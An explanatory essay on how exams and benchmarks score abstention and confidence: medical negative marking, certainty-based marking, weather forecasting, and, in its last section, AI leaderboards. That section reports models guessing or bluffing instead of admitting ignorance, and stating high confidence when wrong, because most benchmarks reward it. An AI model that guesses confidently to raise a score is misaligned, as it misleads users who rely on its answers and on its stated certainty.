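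Another study that Goldik cites tested the effect of leaving blanks more directly. At the end of an exam, Harden and colleagues asked 99 students to answer in red the questions they had left blank. Of the 85 who agreed, 62 gained marks from their extra answers and 23 lost marks. Most of these students had therefore been too cautious, but about a quarter had been better off leaving the questions blank.

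Fairness was another reason. Goldik reports that Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners had dropped negative marking years earlier, after finding that it disadvantaged women, who were more cautious about guessing. Language or culture may also affect candidates' willingness to guess. In a surgical exam in Glasgow, 55% of candidates from countries where English was the official language said they avoided guessing, compared with 80% of those from elsewhere. The anaesthetists' exam drew candidates from many countries and ran in several languages, so the examiners feared that negative marking would be unfair there too.

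One of the arguments for the change weakens the others. In the red-ink study, counting the extra answers left the top ten and bottom ten students in the same order. Goldik concluded that penalties have little merit in an exam meant to rank people. But if penalties hardly affect the ranking, they can't do much harm to cautious candidates either. The order of the top and bottom ten is also weak evidence about the middle, where a few points could decide who passes.

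The examiners' last reason was that medicine is about making decisions, and Goldik wrote that an exam with a "don't know" option and strict penalties encourages only "absolute knowledge". In *No guessing, please*, Gjersvik, a professor at the University of Oslo, also says that doctors often have to decide while uncertain, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Gjersvik describes the head of an exam committee telling a lecture hall of medical students to guess whenever they don't know, since they have a 25% chance of being right and nothing to lose. Gjersvik argues that deciding while uncertain is different from guessing, and that good judgement includes knowing when to wait, gather more information or ask for help.

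Both have a point, because a multiple-choice exam leaves out most of what a doctor can do about uncertainty. A candidate can only answer the question or leave it blank. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis can order a test, look up the condition, watch the patient overnight or call a colleague, and may then be 95% sure. Neither forcing an answer nor adding a "don't know" box gives candidates practice at any of this.

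### Penalties for excess and for danger

Some exams penalise particular kinds of wrong answer. According to Lecturio's *Partial Credit Scoring* (2024), the US nursing licensing exam (the NCLEX) marked each answer as completely right or completely wrong until 2023. The new version gives partial credit and also deducts points on some questions.

The deduction applies when candidates may select as many options as they like, according to training slides from the University of Maryland School of Nursing (2021). Each correct selection earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point, but the total for the question cannot fall below zero. The stated purpose is to stop candidates from getting full marks by selecting everything. AACN, the association of American nursing colleges, describes the same rule in its slides.

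In the Maryland example, candidates must pick out the viruses from a list of seven items. Influenza, hepatitis B and varicella are correct, while chlamydia, Lyme disease, pertussis and tuberculosis are not. A candidate who ticks all seven gets 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes zero. One who ticks the three viruses and tuberculosis gets 3 − 1 = 2. A candidate who is sure of influenza and hepatitis B but only 40% sure of varicella should leave varicella unticked, because ticking it would lose 0.2 points on average.

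But a candidate who recognises none of the items is still better off guessing. One random tick has a three in seven chance of earning a point, and a wrong tick can't lower the score below the minimum of zero. So the rule discourages candidates who already have some points from adding doubtful answers, but gives those who know nothing no reason to leave the question blank. It also treats all errors alike, although some mistakes in nursing are far more serious than others.

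An exam that penalises harm has to distinguish harmful wrong answers from harmless ones. In key-features problems, which test only the critical decisions in a clinical case, examiners can refuse credit to a candidate who picks a dangerous option or too many options. Examiners can also subtract points for dangerous choices. In an invented example, a woman reaches hospital an hour after one side of her body suddenly became weak, and the candidate must choose what the doctor should do next. The correct answer is a brain scan, to find out whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke. An ultrasound of the neck is a poor choice at this stage but does no direct harm. Giving a clot-dissolving drug immediately could kill her if she has a bleed.

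| Response | Number-right scoring | Penalty of 1 for any error | Penalty of 3 for a dangerous error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neck ultrasound | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Clot-dissolving drug | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a candidate thinks the drug is 60% likely to be the right answer, because speed matters in treating strokes, and the scan 40% likely. With a flat penalty of one point, the drug has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the scan 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the candidate chooses the drug. If only dangerous errors lose points, at three points each, the drug's expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 and the scan's is 0.4. A candidate who knows the drug is the risky option then chooses the scan, despite thinking it less likely to be right.

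In effect, each option has its own confidence threshold, which is zero for the harmless options and 75% for the drug. Separate thresholds are closer to clinical practice than a single one, since a doctor needs more certainty before doing something irreversible. But they reward safe action rather than an admission of ignorance. The candidate never has a reason to leave the question blank, because some harmless option always has a positive expected score.

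The penalty can deter only candidates who recognise the danger. A candidate who doesn't know that strokes can involve bleeding sees no reason to hesitate, and loses three points. The penalty then identifies dangerous gaps in knowledge, which may be what a licensing body wants to find. But examiners would have to agree on which options deserve it, and many treatments are dangerous for some patients and right for others.

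Exam writers could also add "call a senior colleague" to the list of options. That would nearly always be a sensible answer to a written question, so examiners would learn little about a candidate who chose it.

### Asking for help in front of a supervisor

When a trainee on a ward asks for help, the supervisor can see what the trainee tried first, whether the request came early enough and whether it was necessary. Many training programmes formalise such judgements in entrustment decisions, which are about how much supervision a trainee still needs for a particular task. A trainee who never calls may be more worrying than one who calls about every routine prescription, even though the second is not ready to work alone.

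A fixed score for "I don't know" cannot separate these cases. An oral examiner can partly separate them by asking a candidate who admits ignorance what they would do next. Some written exams have also moved closer to practice. The final Step of the USMLE includes simulated cases, which, according to USMLE, can affect whether a candidate passes.

However, workplace assessment creates a conflict that machine-marked exams avoid, because the person a trainee would ask for help is often the person who will write their report. Students taking the Dutch progress test admitted ignorance in private, but doing so on a ward round may lower a senior doctor's opinion of the trainee.

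*Dealing with uncertainty* (Harendza, 2024), an editorial in a German journal of medical education, says that students often suppress uncertainty when they constantly have to prove their knowledge, and that they develop ways to hide it. The first claim is based on research by Kennedy and colleagues into how supervisors judge whether trainees are ready to work independently. The second is based on a Canadian study by Lingard and colleagues, who interviewed medical students and observed them presenting cases to their teachers.

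*The ubiquity of uncertainty* (Moffett, Hammond and colleagues, 2021), a review of 97 studies of how students in the health professions learn about uncertainty, reports that the Canadian study had 21 participants. A study of that size can show that students hide doubt and how they do it, but not how common this is or whether students would be more open if someone else graded them.

Moffett and colleagues found that formal teaching about uncertainty was uncommon. Where it existed, it included art-based sessions and clinical case presentations. They also quote Wray and Loo's claim that medical education "rewards those who give correct answers, and often denigrates learners who admit uncertainty". That describes how teachers react at least as much as how exams are marked, and a school could change its exam without changing how its consultants respond to a student who says "I'm not sure".

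### What doctors and students do

One survey tested whether doctors would admit ignorance. Researchers sent an anonymous questionnaire about suspected child abuse to the 2,051 Pennsylvania members of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,165 completed it. One item stated that children with a "Leimkuhler's fracture", which the researchers had made up, were significantly likely to have been abused. Respondents could say that they knew the statement was true or that they knew it was false. The third option was "don't know" or "would be guessing", depending on the version they received.

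Almost all respondents (96.5%) chose the third option, admitting they did not know. The researchers had expected more people to claim knowledge when the alternative was a plain "don't know", but neither the wording nor age, gender or seniority made a significant difference. Among the few who claimed to know, 84% said the statement was true, perhaps because the name sounded plausible. Several specialists in child abuse contacted the researchers to ask what the fracture was, since they had never heard of it.

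These results contradict the common belief that doctors cannot bring themselves to say "I don't know". But they come from a single question in one specialty, and 43% of the doctors did not reply. The conditions also favoured honesty, because the form was anonymous and included an honest option, and no patient or senior colleague was waiting for an answer. The survey shows that doctors can recognise a gap in their knowledge and will admit it on a form, but they may respond differently at the bedside.

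Most other research measures how people feel about uncertainty, which is easier than measuring whether they admit it. *Temporal changes in tolerance of uncertainty among medical students* (Han, Schupack and colleagues, 2015) followed 26 American students from the end of their first year to the end of their fourth. The students answered questions about risk, complexity and ambiguity (here, unreliable or conflicting medical evidence). One question was whether they would avoid making a decision about a treatment if experts disagreed about it.

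The students' aversion to ambiguity fell from 3.05 to 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 6, and their attitudes to risk and complexity did not change significantly. (The scores and discussion show that tolerance of ambiguity increased, although the study's abstract says it decreased.) Han and colleagues suggest that students grow more comfortable with ambiguity as they learn how weak the evidence for many treatments is. This is only a possible explanation, because the study had few students, all from one programme, and no comparison group. The ambiguity scale was also less consistent in the fourth year than in the first.

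*Medical Student Experiences of Uncertainty Tolerance Moderators* (Stephens, Sarkar and Lazarus, 2022) notes that some earlier studies link later stages of training with more tolerance of uncertainty, some with less and some with no difference. The questionnaires used to measure tolerance are less reliable with medical students than with qualified doctors, which could account for part of the disagreement.

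Stephens and colleagues instead asked students what affected them. During 2020, 41 Australian students in the clinical years of their degree wrote 230 diary entries and took part in 40 individual or group interviews. They described four kinds of influence: their own characteristics, the people around them, their academic environment and the chance to reflect on what had happened. Academic factors could help or hinder, while reflection mostly helped. The method is good at uncovering possible influences, but it cannot measure their strength or separate the effect of an exam's scoring rule from that of its subject matter or difficulty.

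### Whether exam scoring is the cause

Exam scoring can affect how doctors treat patients only if candidates respond to the scoring rule and that response becomes a habit of mind. Research on penalties has measured the first step well, and candidates do respond. The second step is supported only by opinion. Gjersvik says that multiple-choice exams harm students' learning and thinking, and Harendza says that they suggest there is always a correct answer. Both are experienced teachers and may well be right, but neither offers data on the effect of a scoring rule.

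The habit would also have to persist outside the exam room, which neither these studies nor the Dutch ones tested. The survey of paediatricians comes closest to testing this, and it counts against a strong version of the claim, that years of number-right scoring leave doctors unable to admit ignorance. Many of those doctors had presumably passed American exams in which guessing was the best policy, yet when nothing depended on the answer, almost all of them declined to guess about a fracture that did not exist.

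They may have treated an exam and a questionnaire as different situations. People can guess on a test because blanks earn nothing without concluding that guessing is acceptable elsewhere. If so, the scoring rule affects behaviour only on the exam, and the rewards of everyday clinical work matter more to whether practitioners admit uncertainty there.

Doctors' reluctance to admit doubt has several possible explanations besides exams, including hierarchy. In an earlier study by Stephens and colleagues, anatomy students said they coped better with uncertainty when teachers acknowledged it and explained the evidence for several possible answers, and worse when teachers presented the subject as settled. Teachers can pass on such attitudes whatever form the exam takes.

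Fear of being sued could also make doctors less likely to admit uncertainty but more likely to defer. A doctor worried about liability might avoid saying "I don't know" to a patient but order more tests and refer more cases. Han and colleagues cite research in which emergency doctors who disliked risk admitted more patients with chest pain to hospital. They also report a link between tolerance of uncertainty and less fear of malpractice claims, though it is unclear which causes which. Patients' expectations could matter as well, if doctors believe that admitting doubt will make patients trust them less, but an anonymous questionnaire cannot detect that effect.

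Selection complicates comparisons between professions or specialties. Tolerance of ambiguity predicts which specialty medical students choose, according to research cited by Han and colleagues, so specialists may differ before they sit a specialist exam. The exam can also affect who enters a specialty. Under the anaesthetists' old rule, a candidate near the pass mark could fail by leaving too many questions blank. A penalty intended to discourage guessing may therefore have kept some cautious people out, which could have made the specialty less cautious overall without changing any individual's habits.

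Researchers could use changes in exam rules to separate these causes, if they measure the right outcome. In 2022 the first level of the licensing exam for American osteopathic doctors, who train at separate medical schools, switched from numerical scores to pass/fail reporting. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of COMLEX-USA Level 1 pass/fail score reporting on student stress*, surveyed 7,309 students who took it in the second year of the new system. Asked to compare the two systems, 60% said the change had reduced their stress, and 75% said it had not altered how long they prepared. The average score fell by about a third of a standard deviation in the first year after the change and then levelled off.

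So candidates across a whole profession responded quickly when the use of their marks changed, as the Turkish university applicants did when they had little chance of a place. But the students in the survey had never taken the exam under the old system and could only imagine how they would have felt. The study measured stress, preparation and scores, but not whether anyone became more willing to admit uncertainty. To find out whether the anaesthetists' examiners made doctors more decisive in October 2008, or only more willing to answer exam questions, someone would have needed to record how often trainees called for help before and after that date.

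## Grading people on how sure they say they are

In most exams, a candidate can only answer a question or leave it blank, so the examiner can't tell a firm answer from a hesitant one. In certainty-based marking, students give an answer and say how sure they are of it, and their marks depend on both. Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), introduced the method there in 1994 for students' self-tests. From 2001, UCL also used it in parts of its medical exams.

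### Three levels and what they pay

Gardner-Medwin (1995), in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, describes a scale with three levels. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks, depending on the level the student chose. A wrong answer costs nothing at level 1, 2 marks at level 2 and 6 marks at level 3. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected marks are:

- Level 1: p
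- Level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- Level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Level 2 gives a higher expected mark than level 1 when p, the student's chance of being right, is above 67%, and level 3 gives the highest when p is above 80%. Students therefore expect the most marks when they choose the level that matches their true confidence, which makes the scheme a coarse proper scoring rule.

Suppose a true/false question states that the heart's natural pacemaker lies in the left atrium, and a student is 75% sure this is false. Level 2 is the best choice, with an expected mark of 1. If the student remembers that the pacemaker sits beside the large vein that enters the right atrium, their confidence might rise to 95%, making level 3 the best choice. If they instead wonder whether they have mixed up the two sides, their confidence might fall to 60%, making level 1 the best choice.

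| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.55 |

Students therefore benefit from looking for reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to trust it. This only works if the penalties rise steeply. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) criticises a similar-looking scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3. Its expected mark is the confidence level multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so level 3 is best whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A student who honestly chose level 1 when unsure of such an answer would score lower on average than a brash one who chose level 3.

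The UCL scheme does not reward abstention. An answer at level 1 can't lose marks, so a student with no idea should still guess, but label the guess as doubtful. In *A Comparative Study between the Conventional MCQ Scores and MCQ with the CBA Scores*, Ghadermarzi, Yazdani and colleagues found that 117 volunteers in an Iranian trial of a related scheme answered 99% of the questions, but indicated that they would have answered only 94% in a conventional exam with penalties.

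### Calibration and reliability

The first results came from London medical students who practised voluntarily on 376 true/false questions before their exams. They were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, so on average they used each level in the range of accuracy where it earns the most marks. Of the 107 sessions that Gardner-Medwin analysed, four showed marked overconfidence at level 3 and none showed significant underconfidence.

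Students were more cautious about choosing level 3 when the marks counted. In a later comparison of 331 students, Gardner-Medwin reports no significant difference between men and women in how often they were right at each level, in practice or in exams. This is somewhat reassuring after the gender gaps in studies of negative marking, but these students knew the system well, having practised on an average of about 1,000 questions each.

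Other students have reported their certainty less accurately. In *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021) studied 334 first-year physiotherapy students over six exams. The students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. The researchers attributed this to attitudes to risk and loss, which can distort what students report even under a proper scoring rule.

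The method also made UCL's exams more reliable. In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) compared it with number-right scoring in 17 medical exams, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 true/false questions. Reliability averaged 0.924 with certainty-based marking and 0.887 with number-right scoring.

Part of that gain could come from measuring a second skill, the ability to judge one's own answers. Gardner-Medwin therefore split each exam in half and checked which score on one half better predicted the number of correct answers on the other. Certainty-based scores were slightly better predictors, with an average correlation of 0.829 against 0.814. Among the weakest third of students, whose results matter most for setting a pass mark, the correlations were 0.460 and 0.428.

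Where students had misjudged their certainty at some level, Gardner-Medwin corrected these scores by raising their marks to what the best level would have earned, so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration. The correction averaged 1.2%. It protects weak students but removes some of the penalty that is supposed to make them careful.

### Finding confident errors

Certainty ratings help distinguish mistakes that students suspected from mistakes they would have acted on. In *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ* (2022), Herbaux, Dupré and colleagues gave 456 sixth-year students in Lille ten questions about patients in general practice. For each question, the students chose from a list of 107 medical tests, or decided that the patient needed none, and rated their certainty from 0% to 100%.

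The students' median certainty was 90% for correct answers and 70% for wrong ones. On the first question, 5.2% of them gave a wrong answer and said they were 100% certain. Teachers could use such results to find and correct false beliefs, but Herbaux and colleagues caution that a badly written question can produce the same pattern.

The students had never rated their certainty this way, which may explain some of the overconfidence. The marking also differed from UCL's. Students could earn a small bonus that rose in a straight line with their stated certainty when they were right, and fell in a straight line when they were wrong. The best way to maximise the bonus was to say either 0% or 100% every time, so the study shows how certain students said they were without a proper scoring rule.

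At the University of Otago in New Zealand, a similar exam counted towards students' results. In *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information from multiple choice question assessments*, Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017) defined certainty by what a student would do next. High certainty meant the student would not need to consult a colleague or a reference. Every question also offered the option "I do not know, so would ask someone or seek a reference", which students chose 4.3% of the time.

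A student who gave more than two moderately or highly unsafe answers with high certainty would fail, however many other answers were right. None of the 330 fifth-year students failed this way. But of the 1,712 answers they gave with high certainty, 447 (about 26%) were wrong, and the students had indicated they would go ahead in those cases without checking. Wrong answers were also more likely to be unsafe when students were highly certain, except among the lowest scorers.

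The Otago exam lets candidates defer in a written test, but this kind of fail rule depends on judgements about safety. The six doctors who rated the wrong options for safety agreed only modestly.

### Whether students get better at judging themselves

*Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Nijmegen in which 389 first-year students each had one practice session with the UCL marks, on one of two topics. Students who had used the marks for a topic did no better on it in the final exam than those who had not. They asked their instructors for help no more often than other students, but the conversations were longer, with a median of 110 seconds instead of 90. One session is a weak test of a method that is supposed to change study habits, and the exam had only five or six questions on each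 topic.

A longer study at Otago also found little change. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* (Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson, 2020) followed 737 students through four tests over two years. The students rated their certainty on every answer but earned no marks for accurate ratings. They were right on 84.2% of their high-certainty answers. The researchers also set a minimum standard for self-monitoring, based on whether students were right more often when they felt more certain. Over the two years, 7.2% of students rose above the standard and 5.6% fell below it, a difference that could be due to chance.

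*Self‐monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education* also reports that accuracy did not vary between semesters after the first, even though students' knowledge differed greatly. However, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2026) found better self-monitoring when they retested people after a delay, and argue that it is not a fixed trait. Medical training alone does not seem to improve self-monitoring much, but these studies do not show what years of practice with certainty-based marks would do.

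### Why few high-stakes exams use it

Gardner-Medwin finds it puzzling that students took to the method readily while teachers made little use of it. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* describes the UCL scheme as a feature of the widely used teaching platform, so a lack of software does not explain the low use. The trials suggest other reasons.

One problem with certainty-based marking is that the marks look low. Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, reports that students who get 80% of answers right typically receive only about 50% of the maximum. A student with the same accuracy who chose certainty level 2 or level 3 throughout would receive 40%. Gardner-Medwin proposed keeping the ordinary percentage and adding a small bonus or deduction based on how well students judged their certainty. In data from the 17 UCL exams, this improved the prediction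 of students' scores on the other half of an exam as much as adding 57% more questions would. For predicting only the number of correct answers, the gain was equivalent to 16% more questions.

The method can also give a higher grade to someone with fewer correct answers. Suppose one student gets 80 out of 100 right and chooses level 3 every time, scoring 240 − 120 = 120. Another gets 75 right, choosing level 3 for 60 answers, all correct, and level 1 for the other 40, of which 15 are correct. That student scores 180 + 15 = 195. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) reports that this effect was the most common worry in written comments from students in Ljubljana. Most of the students thought the method fair (78%) and useful (94%), but they wanted more practice before it counted towards a grade.

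Certainty-based marking can change who passes an exam. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, marked 935 students' exams in Tehran with both methods, using their own table of marks for certainty. Switching from number-right scoring to certainty-based marking turned 34 of the 141 fails into passes and 85 of the 794 passes into fails. The researchers had no separate measure of competence to show which results were right. They also kept the same pass mark although certainty-based scores were lower on average, which may account for some of the new fails.

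Two-thirds of the Tehran students who answered a survey wanted no penalty for a wrong answer given with high certainty. Without that penalty, students would get the best score by claiming high certainty on every answer.

Using this method in licensing exams raises further difficulties. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006), in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, warn that it makes reusing questions a bigger problem, because candidates who have seen a question before can safely claim full certainty. They also found that students tended to be overconfident on questions with one best answer among several, a common format in professional exams. Students also need practice to use the method well, but many candidates sit a licensing exam only once.

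### Forecasters who are scored against the weather

Weather forecasters routinely state probabilities and soon find out what happened. They have argued since the nineteenth century about how to compare forecasts with outcomes, which they call verification. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that a set of experimental tornado forecasts had been right 96.6% of the time. But tornadoes had occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

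In 1950, many verification systems still made forecasters choose between ignoring the score and changing their forecasts to improve it. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, designed the squared-error score so that forecasters would not have to make that choice.

The Weather Bureau began issuing probabilities of rain to the public nationwide in 1965. In 1977, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler published comparisons of such forecasts with the weather that followed, including nearly 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years. The frequency of rain closely matched the stated probabilities, from the lowest to the highest. Forecasters also did well when they gave a temperature range and the probability that the temperature would fall within it.

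Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead. Nine doctors at a walk-in clinic estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, and chest X-rays then showed who had it. Patients given higher estimates were more likely to have pneumonia, but the estimates were far too high. Among patients given a chance of nearly 90%, fewer than one in four had the disease.

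This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some doctors may have used a high number to mean "worth checking". They also had little practice in expressing a diagnosis as a percentage, while the forecasters gave percentages every day.

### What explains the forecasters' record

The scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation, because some forecasters judged their own certainty accurately before Brier proposed it. In 1906 Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer in Western Australia, published results for forecasts graded by confidence. About 99% of those in the top grade were correct, compared with 94% in the next and 79% of those marked doubtful.

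Incentives can still distort forecasts. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that the American broadcaster overstated small chances of rain. When it gave a 20% chance, rain fell only about 5% of the time. Viewers may resent unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day, which would give a broadcaster a reason to exaggerate. The Weather Channel published its probabilities and could check them within days, so public forecasts and fast feedback do not guarantee calibration.

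Feedback has the best experimental support as a way to improve calibration. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But the skill carried over only modestly to some related tasks, and not at all to others. Murphy and Daan (1984) saw a similar improvement among working forecasters in the Netherlands, whose probabilities were better in the second year of an experiment, after feedback on the first. The experiment had no comparison group, so the extra year of experience may have helped too.

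That limited carry-over suggests that it matters whether the cases are alike. A forecaster answers much the same question every day, while a doctor sees coughs, chest pain and rashes, and may never learn how a patient fared. Expert bridge players are more like forecasters. *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (Keren, 1987) found that they were well calibrated about their chances of making a contract, and better calibrated than amateurs. Nobody had been scoring their probabilities, but they had played a great many hands and seen each result within minutes.

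Yet the doctors in the pneumonia study saw an average of about 170 coughing patients each and were still badly calibrated. Repetition probably helps only if people record a probability and later compare it with the outcome. A doctor who never writes down "90%" can't find out that the figure should have been 20%. Regularly publishing probabilities may matter mainly because it creates that record, though no study has separated its effect from that of the feedback and scoring that came with it.

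The studies of students fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. UCL's self-tests showed students whether each answer was right, and how many marks it had earned, as soon as they stated their certainty. Otago's students got feedback two weeks after the test closed. They learned what share of their answers had been right at each level of certainty and in each subject, but not which of their confident answers had been wrong.

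## How AI benchmarks and leaderboards score "I don't know"

Most AI benchmarks use number-right scoring, like the American medical licensing exam (USMLE), and some also use its questions. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the USMLE, as one of the most common medical benchmarks. Mathematics contests have supplied questions too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, counted the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination towards its main index until a revision in January 2026, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

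Number-right scoring probably matters more on a leaderboard than in a licensing exam. A candidate comfortably above the USMLE's pass mark gains little from a few lucky guesses, but a leaderboard has no pass mark, so every extra correct answer can move a model up the ranking. New doctors also work under supervisors who can see how they handle doubt, whereas someone choosing between models may see only the scores. Guessing when unsure is a test-taking trick, and Griot et al. (2025) warn that benchmarks modelled on exams like the USMLE may overstate clinical understanding because they reward such tricks and pattern recognition.

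### Adding "I don't know" to medical questions

Guo and colleagues changed the options in existing medical questions to see whether models would abstain. They tested 17 models on MedQA, a second set of exam-style questions, and difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In one experiment, they kept three wrong answers and replaced the correct one with an option to abstain, which read "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

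On the real cases, GPT-5.2, the most advanced model in the study, chose "None of the above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time, the same rate as picking one of the four options at random, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. In the remaining cases it chose a wrong answer.

The marking scheme cannot explain these choices, because abstaining was the correct answer and would have earned the points. GPT-5.2 may have mistaken a wrong answer for the right one, or may have followed the usual pattern of exam questions, in which one of the listed answers is right. Neither explanation accounts for the effect of the wording, since the model's medical knowledge was the same in all three versions.

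Larger models in the same family were generally more accurate, but their tendency to abstain did not increase as much. Guo and colleagues call this gap the "humility deficit". Having models write out their reasoning first raised abstention by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, which closed only a small part of the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether offering an option to abstain helps. Guo and colleagues report that merely including "I don't know" among the options led to more wrong answers. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that explicit abstention options consistently led to safer abstention and helped far more than larger models or more advanced prompts. The two teams altered their questions in different ways, which may explain the difference. Neither result suggests that larger models alone will solve the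 problem.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison of two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions. Some of the questions have no correct option, and some don't give enough information to answer. The models also had to state how confident they were.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
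| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions with a missing answer that the model recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure, and its ability to spot a missing answer improved more than its accuracy did. It still failed to recognise nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence remained high when it was wrong. The two models differ in generation as well as size, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about larger models within a family.

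### A survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards, most of them in June 2025, to find out how common number-right scoring is. Together, the leaderboards cover ten different benchmarks. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks and have three in common. The other two each rank models on a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
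|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | Correct option | None |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | Correct option | None |
| IFEval | Writing to precise instructions | Following the instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Matching the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Marks on a 10-point scale | Minimal |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Correct option or exact match | None |
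| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Correct answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Correct option | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Repair passes the tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | Correct answer | None |

Even the exception, WildBench, may favour guessing. An AI grader scores each response under instructions to give 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" might therefore get 4 while a fluent, invented answer gets 5. Under accuracy scoring, a wrong answer gets the same score as an abstention. Here it would score higher, so guessing would help a model's score even with no chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues base this concern on the wording of the instructions, not on a test of how graders apply them.

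AI graders can also reward bluffing because they sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics. A confident wrong answer may therefore earn a point that an abstention would not.

The survey covers only a small part of AI testing. Kalai and colleagues point out that HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which do allow "I don't know". In one, a test for social bias, the model reads about two people fleeing a bombing, is told their religions and has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the researchers wanted to know what the most prominent leaderboards reward, and developers do report scores on the benchmarks they surveyed. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

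Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which might prefer to attribute hallucinations to benchmarks made by others, but the scoring rules are public and anyone can check them. The age of the evidence is a bigger limitation. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and by October 2026 Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the original Humanity's Last Exam from its index.

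### Stated confidence in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions and requires a model to give a confidence score from 0% to 100% with each answer. It reports accuracy as the main score and calibration error as a separate statistic, which measures how far the confidence scores are from the model's actual success rate. The certainty-based marking that UCL used for medical students also asked for a level of certainty, but used it to change the mark.

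A model can therefore do well on both accuracy and calibration by guessing and stating low confidence. Suppose it faces 100 questions on which its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it guesses every time and states 10% confidence, it can expect about 10 correct answers and almost no calibration error. If it abstains every time, it gets none right, and its calibration error can't be much lower.

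Abstaining may also make a model's calibration look very poor. Under the official marking instructions, which Artificial Analysis uses unchanged, the AI judge records a confidence of 100% when a response does not give a figure. A model that replied only "I don't know" to all 100 questions would be marked as wrong and completely certain every time, with a calibration error of 100%. To avoid this, it would have to add that its confidence was 0%.

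Kalai and colleagues object more generally to treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error without ever giving a false answer.

### Benchmarks that count wrong answers separately

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini guessed much more than GPT-5-mini, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Readers can detect guessing only if they look at all three figures. Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy often serves as SimpleQA's headline metric, contrary to its makers' intent, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

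Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, mention other metrics that earlier factual benchmarks have used. One is the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. On its own this rewards extreme caution, since a model could score 100% by answering a single easy question. Another is the F-score, which averages that share with ordinary accuracy in a way that gives more weight to the lower of the two (a harmonic mean). If C is the share of all questions that the model gets right and A is the share it attempts, the formula is:

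F = 2C/(1 + A)

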